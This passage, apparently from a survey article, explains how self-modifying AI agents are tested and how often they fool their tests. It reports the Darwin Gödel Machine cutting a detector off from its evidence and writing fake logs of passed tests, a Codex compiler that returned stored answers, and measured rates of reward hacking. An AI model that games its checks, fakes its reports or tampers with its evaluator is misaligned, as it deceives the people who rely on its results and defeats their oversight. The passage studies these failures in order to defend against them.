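When the system erases scores, it must grade some old work again. If it replaced the evaluator after each of 1,000 evaluations, it could need about 500,000 regradings. The system therefore allows replacements only at checkpoints whose spacing doubles each time, which limits the total to 2,000 regradings. It also saves money by regrading old work only when the search returns to the agent that produced it.

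The larger drawback of changing the evaluator is that it makes agents harder to compare across epochs. If one epoch's evaluator accepts 60% of an agent's papers and the next accepts 50%, the drop doesn't show that the writing got worse. Evaluators can still be compared across the whole run because they are all checked against the same anchor, and coding agents can be compared because they still have to pass fixed tests. For papers and mathematical proofs, the system can identify only the best agent of each epoch. Iacob and colleagues had to use a separate panel of fixed judges to compare these agents after the search.

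The coding results are the easiest to interpret because the final tests were fixed and were not used in the search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen system's best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with frozen evaluators. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance may account for some of the gap.

In paper writing, the average acceptance rate across four automated reviewers rose from 21.8% with frozen evaluators to 38.8% at nearly the same search cost. One of those reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself, but without it the rate still rose from 25.7% to 42.0%. No human experts judged the papers, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the science was better.

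The results for proofs were mixed. The best Red Queen agent received an average grade of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively. The human-designed system earned full marks on 55.0% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the Red Queen agent.

A changing evaluation can also correct a judge's bias. The reviewer from the search with frozen evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective put half its weight on correctly accepting good papers from the anchor, a quarter on correctly rejecting bad ones, and a quarter on rejecting the collected AI-written papers. The selected reviewer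 accepted human-written and AI-written papers at similar rates, about 30%, and 80% of its decisions on the human-written papers were correct.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody established. The new reviewer's greater strictness also led it to reject papers it should have accepted. Half the human papers in the anchor had originally been accepted, but the new reviewer accepted only 32% of the full set. Together with its accuracy of 80%, this implies that it rejected nearly four in ten of the originally accepted papers.

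An evaluation that changes over time is still limited by its anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would allow the evaluators to drift, while a good one holds them to distinctions it already contains. Other objectives, such as rejecting the collected AI papers, can go beyond those distinctions, but the anchor can't be used to check whether these objectives are right.

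The support company could link its old and new measures more simply by running a reference version on both. If version A resolves 70% of the old test cases but 62% of the new ones, a later version that resolves 66% of the new cases is an improvement on A.

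## How to tell an improvement from noise and slow decline

Even with a good measure, an agent's score depends partly on luck. An agent that can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind might solve 26 of 60 in one test and 34 in the next without having changed. The simplest acceptance rule, which keeps a change if the score rises, is often wrong because a single edit may affect the score much less than luck does.

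### Sixty tasks are too few

Suppose a version's true success rate is p and an operator tests it on n independent tasks. The standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 60, that is 6.5 percentage points. A comparison between two versions, each tested on its own 60 tasks, combines two such errors:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.091.

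If an edit lowers the agent's true score by 3 points, the candidate still comes out ahead about 37% of the time, or 34% if the rule rejects exact ties, because the loss is only a third of the 9-point standard error. An edit that raises the true score by 3 points passes the same rule, with ties rejected, only 59% of the time.

More tasks help, but slowly. The usual aim is a test that accepts a worthless change no more than 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and detects a real difference d in 80% of cases (80% power). The number of tasks each version needs is roughly

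n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

For a difference of 3 points, this comes to about 3,400 tasks per version. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and even agents that pass every stage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation attempt only 200.

Testing both versions on the same tasks is much more efficient, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails help to separate them. If only the candidate solves a share b of the tasks and only the current version solves a share c, the estimated difference is b − c and its standard error is about √((b + c)/n). If the versions disagree on 10% of 60 tasks, the standard error falls from 9 points to 4, and the edit that makes the agent 3 points worse passes about 17% of the time instead of 34%.

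| True difference | Separate tasks (per version) | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30,900 | 12,400 | 6,200 |
| 3 points | 3,400 | 1,400 | 680 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 490 | 250 |

The saving from pairing depends on how consistent the agent is. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, two identical copies would disagree on half the tasks and pairing would save nothing. Running each task several times reduces this noise, but each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

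### The highest scorer was probably lucky

A search usually tests several candidates and keeps the best. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts a different set of 60 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 10 percentage points. This would look like an improvement from 50% to 60%, although no version had improved. If all ten attempt the same tasks and any two get different results on 10% of them, the winner still scores about 4 points above the group's average. Testing the winner again on new tasks removes this bias, because its luck on the first tasks doesn't affect its results on the new ones.

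The bias also builds up when an agent proposes one change at a time. After 100 equally good versions with independent errors, the highest score is about 16 points too high. If the system stores old scores and requires each candidate to beat the record, an agent that solves 50% of tasks ends up with a record of about 66%. A candidate that is truly 5 points better would beat that record only about 4% of the time. The system could instead retest the current version in every round, but then nearly half of worthless changes would pass.

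Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable because the changes start to depend on it. A model that reads the failed tasks can write an instruction that helps only with those tasks. Even if the model never sees them, each verdict still fits the agent a little more closely to the test, since changes that suit the test survive and later changes build on them. The second set of tasks in *Self-Harness* has this weakness. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that a gain on validation data is not enough unless the range of versions the agent can reach stays bounded relative to the amount of data. An agent free to write any code could reach a version that stores the answers to all 60 tasks.

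*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains why the standard remedies are awkward here. A larger test set only postpones the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing. Correcting for the total number of tests requires knowing that number in advance, and may make each test so strict that real gains fail it. Using fresh tasks in every round would make the comparison valid again, but few agents have a steady supply of tasks with known answers.

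### Betting against the current version

*PACE* measures how often the simple rule errs. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems under an editable system prompt, and a separate model proposed one edit per round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 problems every round. Each decision was audited on another 120 problems that the rule never used.

In one set of runs, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly. The simple rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement when audited. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. Every adopted change had raised the score on the 40 problems, which was an outside measure, so a log of those scores would have shown a gain with every change even as the agents drifted.

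ZayxShawn proposes replacing the simple rule with a kind of bet. The candidate and the current version attempt the same problems, and the test ignores those on which they agree. The stake, E, starts at 1. The test multiplies E by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and halves it when only the current version is right. The system adopts the candidate once E reaches 20.

Eight wins in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With two losses, the candidate needs 11 wins. If the candidate is no better than the current version, wins are at most as likely as losses, and the average stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the system checks the stake, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Stopping an ordinary fixed-size test at the first good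 result would raise its error rate.

To check that the bet doesn't block real improvements, ZayxShawn gave the agents a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. PACE made one change per run, which was to remove that instruction. The simple rule made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were not improvements. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while the simple rule gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. There were only five runs, so the difference in averages could be chance.

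A gain of 57 or 74 points is easy to detect. When removing the planted instruction was worth only about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and the simple rule 18. PACE would lose a larger share of smaller gains. With bets of this size, a candidate's stake tends to grow only if it wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so an improvement that wins 55% of them will usually fail however long the test lasts. Smaller bets would give it a better chance, but the test would need more problems.

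### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE limits the risk of adopting a worthless change for each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 100 worthless changes, PACE may still adopt about five. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of adopting even one over the whole run. Like the original Gödel machine, it requires a justification before each rewrite, but it accepts statistical evidence instead of proof.

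Their method has a fixed error budget δ, such as 5%. The k-th test may use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where α_k is its permitted chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, so the chance of any false acceptance stays below 5% too. For this to work, each candidate must be final before the system draws the observations that test it. The agent must also have no way to alter the evaluator or the record of how much budget remains.

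In one demonstration, the system trained an image classifier and tested changes to its learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the images used to select it and 11.9 points in a separate confirmation test with 25,000 paired draws. The second gained 0.43 points on the selection images. In confirmation, only the second candidate was right 401 times and only the older model was right 405 times, so the system kept the older model. At least part of the 0.43-point gain had come from choosing the candidate by its score on the selection images.

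Stricter rules for accepting changes can require many more evaluations and miss real improvements. In a simulated search over settings for a numerical method, a rule that tested each change on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The budgeted rule accepted none, but it needed nearly nine times as many evaluations to reach final settings that solved 77.7% of the tasks, compared with 75.8% for the eight-task rule. A plain 5% test for every change also made no errors and used fewer evaluations than the budgeted rule. In other simulations, the budgeted rule made fewer false acceptances than the plain test, but almost all of those it prevented were changes with no effect. It finished with lower performance because it missed more real improvements.

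*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected share of adopted changes that are bad, rather than the chance that any of them is bad. The permitted error for a test grows with the number of changes already adopted, because one mistake among ten changes is a smaller share than one among two. The same amount of budget that permits a 1% error level for the first change permits 5% after four adoptions.

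TRUST also adjusts for reused tasks by requiring stronger evidence when a task is likely to have appeared in an earlier test. In the main experiments, the evidence had to show that a candidate was less than 10 points worse than the current version if all the tasks were new, and less than 8 points worse if all were reused. Gao and colleagues chose the size of this adjustment by judgement and have no method for deriving it from data.

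The experiments compared acceptance rules over 30 rounds, with two models and three benchmarks of reading and programming. Each setting had 200 tasks for deciding which changes to accept and 300 others for the final test. On average, 45.6% of the changes accepted by the simple rule were not improvements, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the simple rule and less than 0.1 under TRUST.

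Final performance differed much less. TRUST gained an average of 24.8 points and the simple rule 23.6, and the simple rule did better in two of the six settings. The simple rule adopted many bad changes but also 38% to 60% of the good ones, while TRUST adopted only 11% to 21%. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method did worst. One adopted no changes, and the other adopted three across all its runs. With a few hundred tasks, a rule strict enough to prevent almost all errors may also prevent almost all progress.

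Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies a fixed error budget to a complete coding agent and records the evidence for every accepted change. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the system's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The larger gain, five tasks, is about one standard error in an unpaired comparison. The result is somewhat stronger because both conditions used the same tasks, but it would take a larger test to show how much of the gain is real.

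### Gains on failures and losses on successes

A single score can hide the fact that an agent now fails tasks it used to pass, because newly passed tasks offset the losses. Agents usually write changes in response to failed tasks, so gains are most likely on those tasks, while any damage affects tasks that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the gain must be to make up for the damage.

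Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. Its tasks divide into a failed part, with weight Z, and a previously successful part, with weight 1 − Z. A task that fails in three runs out of ten counts 30% towards the first and 70% towards the second. Let L be the failed part's contribution to the change in the overall score, and let δ be a limit on the average change, up or down, in the successful part. Then

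overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

In the worst case, the whole permitted change on successful tasks is a loss. If the rule requires a contribution of at least λ from the failed tasks, an overall gain is certain when λ > (1 − Z)δ.

With Z = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, λ must be greater than 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. In 1,000 tasks, the agent currently solves 600 and fails 400. The edit might lose 30 of the successes, so it has to fix more than 30 of the failures, or more than 7.5% of them.

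The true values of L, Z and the change on successful tasks are unknown, so the paper's Two-Gate rule works with estimates. The estimated gain on failed tasks must reach a threshold τ (tau), and the estimated change on successful tasks must stay within δ. The rule also requires a positive margin after allowing for errors:

Δ = τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D) > 0.

Here Z is the estimated failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the margins of error for the three estimates. If each margin is 0.02 in the example, τ must be greater than 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.07, or about 0.063, which is more than double the gain the edit would have to show if the estimates were exact.

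At each step, this rule keeps the chance of adopting a change whose true gain is below Δ within a limit set in advance. If the limits for all steps add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's total gain is at least the sum of the margins Δ of the changes it adopted. The steps don't have to be independent, which is essential for an agent whose later changes build on earlier ones.

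The guarantee has demanding conditions. The system can't judge a change on the tasks that inspired it. It must run both versions again on the evaluation tasks, because the original failures were partly bad luck and the results would tend to improve even without the change. After each adoption, it has to collect new reference data, since the old records describe the previous agent and were already used to choose its successor. The kinds of tasks users bring must not change in response to the agent, although Cai and colleagues give corrections for cases where such a change can be measured.

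The score also has to closely match what people want. If it can be wrong by up to 0.015 on any outcome, a guaranteed gain of 0.03 may reflect no real improvement, because the error can raise the new version's score and lower the old one's. An average can also hide large losses in small groups of tasks. With δ = 0.05, a group that makes up a tenth of the successful tasks could lose as much as half its score.

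The rule also has a performance ceiling. An agent that rarely fails has few failures left to fix, and the gain from fixing them may not outweigh the full loss that the rule assumes. In the simplest case, where the score is just the success rate, a δ of 0.05 stops the rule from approving anything once the agent solves about 95% of its tasks, and sooner when the estimates are uncertain. Better versions may still exist, but the rule can't confirm them. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule that subtracts the loss measured for each candidate instead of the full assumed loss. It can approve changes above the ceiling, but the remaining gains are small, so confirming them takes more runs.

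Their experiment suggests that validation often rejects good changes for lack of evidence. An agent that solved data science problems proposed 288 changes using three methods. Repeated tests on separate tasks indicated that between 26% and 39% of the proposals from each method met a modest target, but the validation rule, which used 48 tasks, approved only two. One rejected change had an estimated contribution of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8 points and the rule required 5. Later runs confirmed that this change improved results on the separate tasks.

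The target in this experiment allowed an average change of 0.50 on previously successful tasks. A contribution of 0.05 would guarantee an overall gain only for an agent that failed more than 90% of the time, by the condition λ > (1 − Z)δ. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many improvements a cautious test misses than of how well the guarantee works.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

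An operator can also reduce mistakes by improving the proposals before they reach the test. Suppose every edit makes the agent either 3 points better or 3 points worse, and the system tests each version on its own set of 60 tasks and rejects ties. If one proposal in five is helpful, about 69% of the adopted edits will be harmful. If half the proposals are helpful, that share falls to 36% with the same test.

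*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecasting program to the system from *Hyperagents*. Before an edited agent runs, a language model reads the code change, the parent agent's results and the records of earlier edits, then predicts the outcome of each task. If the predicted score, corrected for past bias, is below the parent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise its edit. The system tests every edited agent whatever the forecast, so a wrong forecast wastes effort but doesn't hide the real result.

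In one case, an edit left part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The agent then checked and repaired the file, and the revised version solved 11 tasks.

Every five generations of the search, the agent writes a new version of the forecasting program, which replaces the old one only if it predicts later results better. The forecaster therefore has its own fitness function, which tests each new version on results that did not exist when the agent wrote it.

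The starting agent solved 16.3% of 166 programming tasks that were not used in the search. The median gain over five runs was 13.25 points (about 22 tasks) with forecasts and 5.42 points (about nine tasks) without. In a separate experiment on grading mathematical proofs, agents that used a forecaster developed on other kinds of work were 8 points more accurate on 100 held-out tasks than agents without a forecaster, and 4 points more accurate than agents whose forecaster had started from scratch.

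To achieve the programming gains, complete runs with forecasts used about 3.4 times as many tokens as runs without them. Xie and colleagues also measured the best score found so far, averaged over the search. Forecasting raised this measure by 46% over the same number of generations, but by only 10.9% for the same number of tokens. Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a second look at its work. When the comparison system revised every edit without a forecast, forecasting's remaining advantage on this measure was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for the forecasts themselves.

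### Small losses that pass every check

An agent can decline even when each change is carefully tested. Operators often have good reasons to tolerate a small loss. A new version may be cheaper to run, or the test may be unable to rule out a one-point loss. But if the acceptance rule compares each candidate only with the version before it, these losses can add up. An agent that began by solving 70% of its tasks could fall to 50% after twenty accepted changes that each lost one point.

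TRUST could in principle let small losses add up. Its formal guarantee counts a change as bad only if it loses at least the tolerated amount, which was 10 points in the main experiments. A series of changes that each lost 9 points would not count as bad, although nothing like this happened in the tests. Wu and colleagues note that Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied the same problem in medical prediction software in 2021. Feng's team called it "bio-creep", meaning deterioration over a series of approvals when each new version only has to be not much worse than an approved one.

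Comparing each candidate with a frozen reference version exposes the accumulated loss, which is far easier to detect than the loss at each step. If each version is tested on a separate set of tasks, detecting a one-point loss takes about 31,000 tasks per version, while detecting a 20-point loss takes about 77. An operator who can run only 100 tasks has almost no chance of detecting any one of the twenty one-point losses but a good chance of detecting their sum.

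The operator can build this comparison into the acceptance rule by refusing any candidate that scores more than, say, 3 points below the reference. Successive small losses then count toward a single limit instead of each being measured against a new one. The test's noise must still be low enough to detect a 3-point drop.

Comparing the agent only with the original version may not be enough. If the agent improves from 70% to 85% and then slips to 72%, it still beats the original despite having lost 13 points. Comparing it with the best version so far as well would reveal the loss. The operator should choose that version by its score on fresh tasks, because the highest score in the search log probably includes some luck. Both versions are useful for comparison only while the operator can run the model they were built on.

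The software engineer Arpit Bhayani recommends a similar comparison for the text of an agent's instructions. He would check each edit against the original specification as well as the previous version, and let the agent change examples and phrasing but never the goal or the constraints. He offers no measurements, and comparing texts can't show how behaviour has changed. But it takes little effort and might catch a missing constraint that no test covers.

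Existing systems protect against some of these losses. As Cai and colleagues describe them, MOSS tests changes to an agent's source code against failures from real use, asks the user to approve each update, and restores the earlier version if the new one fails its health checks. HarnessX checks whether a candidate fails tasks the agent had solved before.

Health checks can catch an update that stops the agent from working, but they miss a one-point drop in performance because the agent still runs normally. Checks on individual tasks are more sensitive, but they must allow for chance. If an agent solves each of 60 familiar tasks 90% of the time, its chance of solving all of them in one attempt is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. A rule that forbade any new failure would therefore reject nearly every candidate, including an exact copy of the current agent.

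Self-Harness requires that a candidate's score not fall on either of two sets of tasks, which reduces false acceptances. If each set had 60 tasks and each version were tested on new tasks, an edit that truly lowered both scores by 3 points would pass about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for a single set. An edit that truly raised both scores by 3 points would also pass less often, about 43% of the time instead of 59%. Each candidate is still compared with the current harness, so losses that pass the test can accumulate.

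Rollback depends on a complete version history. If an operator has kept all twenty versions and finds that the latest is worse than the first, testing the tenth shows which half contains most of the decline. Four or five such comparisons will find the edit responsible if only one caused the decline. But if each edit lowered the score by one point, no single edit is responsible, and the operator must either restore a much older version or test the edits in groups.

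Restoring an old version also discards any useful changes made since. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring can't recover resources already spent, or opportunities that a different path might have offered. An operator who compares the agent with the reference after every five changes has fewer edits to search and less work to lose than one who waits for users to complain.

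## How agents exploit or alter the measure

Karl Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), bred creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. Each generation had several hundred creatures, and the most successful at a task became the parents of the next. For movement over land, the fitness function was average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over instead of walking. Falling moved them quickly enough to earn a high score. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle to a stable height before the test began.

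Creatures selected for speed may fall over instead of walking, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Speed is a reasonable sign of walking ability among animals that nobody has selected for speed. Once speed determines which creatures reproduce, selection favours every way of being fast, including falling over, which is easier to discover than walking.

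The simulation measured the creatures' speed correctly, but speed was a poor proxy for walking. An agent can also interfere with the evaluation and make the measurement wrong. *The artificial life lesson*, an article on the history of this research, describes both failures in GenProg, a system that repairs software by mutation and selection. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Another test compared a program's output with a file containing the correct output. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, and every program tested after that got a perfect score. A better test would catch the empty list, but protecting the answer file requires storing it where the program can't access it.

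### A perfect score for the wrong change

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding system, interfered with its evaluation in an experiment meant to make it more honest. When the record of its earlier steps grew very long, the underlying model sometimes wrote fake output for a tool it had never run, in one case reporting that a set of tests had passed. Sakana AI adds that these false logs stayed in the agent's context, so it later treated its changes as tested.

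Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to reduce such false claims, scoring each version on three coding tasks with a maximum of 2 points. One version reached 1.67 without any exploit, after its ancestors had improved the detection of false claims and tried several remedies. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been instructed to leave the detector's evidence alone, but it changed its own code so that the detector no longer received that evidence. The detector therefore found no false claims, even though the agent had not solved the problem.

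An acceptance rule based only on this score would have chosen the second version. The researchers discovered the exploit because the system records every version, its ancestors and its code changes, which let them trace the perfect score to a specific edit. The record didn't prevent the exploit, and Sakana AI says prevention needs more work.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. They report that exploits were more common when they left the code visible, but give no rates. Hiding the code was not enough because the agent still produced the records that the code checked. Comments in the modified code described the edit as a change in how the agent kept records, so the episode doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, though the edit would have raised the score whatever the reason for it.

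### How often visible gains are real

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports how often agents improve a visible score without improving a more realistic hidden one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the whole study in *SpecBench*, alongside a larger benchmark. In each 100-step run, the agents repeatedly edited a program, ran the visible test and built on promising versions.

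The first setting had 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which an agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The visible test timed the kernel on its own, while the hidden test timed neural network training in a complete program that used the kernel. The second setting had ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, for which agents look for good approximate methods because exact solutions are impractical. The visible score used a limited set of cases, and the hidden score used the full set.

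The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible result improved and the hidden one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. When nothing was done to prevent it, the KernelBench rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The order was reversed on ALE-Bench, where the rates were 55.7%, 43.3% and 33.3% respectively, so there is little reason to think any of the three models is less prone to reward hacking in general.

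Longer searches made the problem worse. After ten steps on KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a hidden gain. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents make most of their legitimate improvements early, then increasingly select changes that help only with the visible test.

They also tried a remedy called retrospection, in which the model reviews the history of its search and judges whether it has been exploiting the test. If it finds a problem, the system adds a warning to later prompts. The five agent configurations differed only in when this review took place.

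| When the model reviewed its search | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two configurations reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points. Reviews helped at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, for no clear reason, so chance may explain part of the effect. The configuration that did best on KernelBench did worst on ALE-Bench. Retrospection did not change the score, so a version that exploited the test could still win after the model had recognised the exploit.

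These rates don't measure deliberate cheating, because an honest improvement can also count as reward hacking. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. The agents also edited the programs they were given, not their own harnesses. The study therefore shows what repeated selection on a visible score does to code, and applying that result to self-modification is an inference.

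The newer benchmark, SpecBench, has 30 larger tasks, from a simple data parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while its hidden tests combine features in ways that the task description requires. One agent's database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables, group rows and filter results, but it couldn't do all three in one query because the code for each feature didn't share the necessary information. Failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits.

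The gap between visible and hidden pass rates also tended to grow with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But task size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

### Why self-modification makes exploits last

In the most extreme SpecBench case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected this version over the real compiler because it had the higher visible score.

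In that search, the exploit produced only one bad compiler. A self-modifying agent builds its next version from the winner, so later versions inherit the exploit. The acceptance rule then also favors keeping it. Suppose an agent truly solves 50% of its tasks, and an exploit raises its score to 60%. If an edit removes the exploit and raises the true solve rate by 4 points, the score falls from 60% to 54% and the rule rejects the edit. If another edit lowers the true solve rate by 3 points but increases the exploit's contribution by 5 points, the score rises to 62% and the rule accepts it.

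Stricter statistics don't solve this problem, because the increase in the score is real and repeatable. The betting test described earlier adopts a candidate after eight straight wins over the current version. If neither ever loses a task, an exploit that adds 10 points would get eight wins in about 80 tasks on average, while a genuine 3-point improvement would need about 270.

Training can also build an exploit into the model's weights. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but found the published fix and used it to build their own. Their fixes then passed the tests, so training could reinforce searching for the answer. This habit is harder to remove than an exploit in a few lines of harness code.

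A self-modifying coding agent needs permission to edit files and run programs, so it can also change any grading scripts, answer files or logs in the same workspace. If the current version has corrupted the measure, comparing it with a frozen reference version offers no protection, because the comparison will show a large improvement.

### Separating the agent from its evaluator

The direct way to prevent interference is to keep the evaluation where the agent can't alter it. A separate evaluator has its own copies of the tests and grading code, runs the candidate and records what happens. It can't rely on the candidate's logs, because control over the evidence was enough for the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit to work.

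Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested AIDE², a system with partial separation. It rewrites the code of an agent that works on problems such as training machine learning models. The agent sees a public score while solving a problem, but the system grades the finished solution on private data and keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade improves. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and adopted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

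The researchers then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which had not been used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One likely reason is that solutions that exploit the public score tend to do poorly on private data, so agents that produce them are less likely to be selected. The evidence is limited because the drop was from 21 to 12 of 38 test combinations, which reused the same kernels in different training programs, and all the agents came from a single run. Srikanth and colleagues also couldn't tell which rewrites had caused the drop.

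One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. The researchers remark that the agent fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it, but the crash probably lowered the agent's own grade, so the repair was also in its interest. The patch shows that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, and a less helpful edit might have used the same access.

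Separating an agent from the code that measures its performance also doesn't fix a poor proxy. Sims's creatures had no access to that code, but they still scored well on speed by falling over.

### What held-out tests miss

Held-out tests can expose a poor proxy, as they did with the stored compiler answers, but only if they differ from the visible tests in the right way. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of short programming problems, found that held-out tests did little to improve detection of reward hacking, while a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. SpecBench's held-out tests may have found more because they required programs to do something the visible tests didn't cover, such as combining features. But Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap doesn't prove a program is correct, since the held-out tests are also limited.

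Moving harder tests into the visible set gives agents better guidance but doesn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They think more tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks guidance, and can backfire when the work is too difficult.

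A copied answer can pass every held-out test because it is correct. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An automated auditor concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro attempts. This figure comes from a vendor and depends on the auditor's judgement, but the model's score also dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the projects' histories and restricted internet access. Copying a published fix may be acceptable in ordinary work, but in a test it makes the agent look more capable of solving new problems than it is.

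Held-out tests also lose value when they guide selection, and in AIDE² the agent that proposed the rewrites could see the private grades. An operator can reserve another test for auditing. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models with an evaluator that has known loopholes and uses a strict evaluator only to check the results. The audit stays independent only as long as nobody uses its results to choose the next version.

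### Reading the changes

A person who reads the code may recognise an exploit that no test was designed to catch, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. But agents can write more code than anyone has time to review, and some problems are less obvious than a table of stored answers. Each part of the faulty database program looked reasonable on its own. Srikanth and colleagues describe their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and don't know which components improve performance or whether some do nothing.

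A separate language model can read more than a person can, but it will also miss exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 agent runs in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacking. A reviewer with a 63% chance of catching each of five unrelated exploits would miss at least one about 90% of the time.

Human supervision also has limited value if people rely on the same incomplete tests as the agent. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under what they describe as continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests, but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors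 had a failing test that showed the problem.

Inspection is more practical when reviewers concentrate on adopted changes. In the AIDE² run, a reviewer would have had to read seven adopted rewrites instead of 99 proposals. Changes that affect logging or testing, or that cause a sudden jump in the score, deserve the most attention. The Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit had both warning signs.

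## What a rising score can leave out

An agent can earn a higher score honestly and still lose something people value. Selection on task success keeps edits that raise the score, whatever else they change. A property that nobody scores can therefore drift, and it will tend to decline if edits that help with the task also weaken it.

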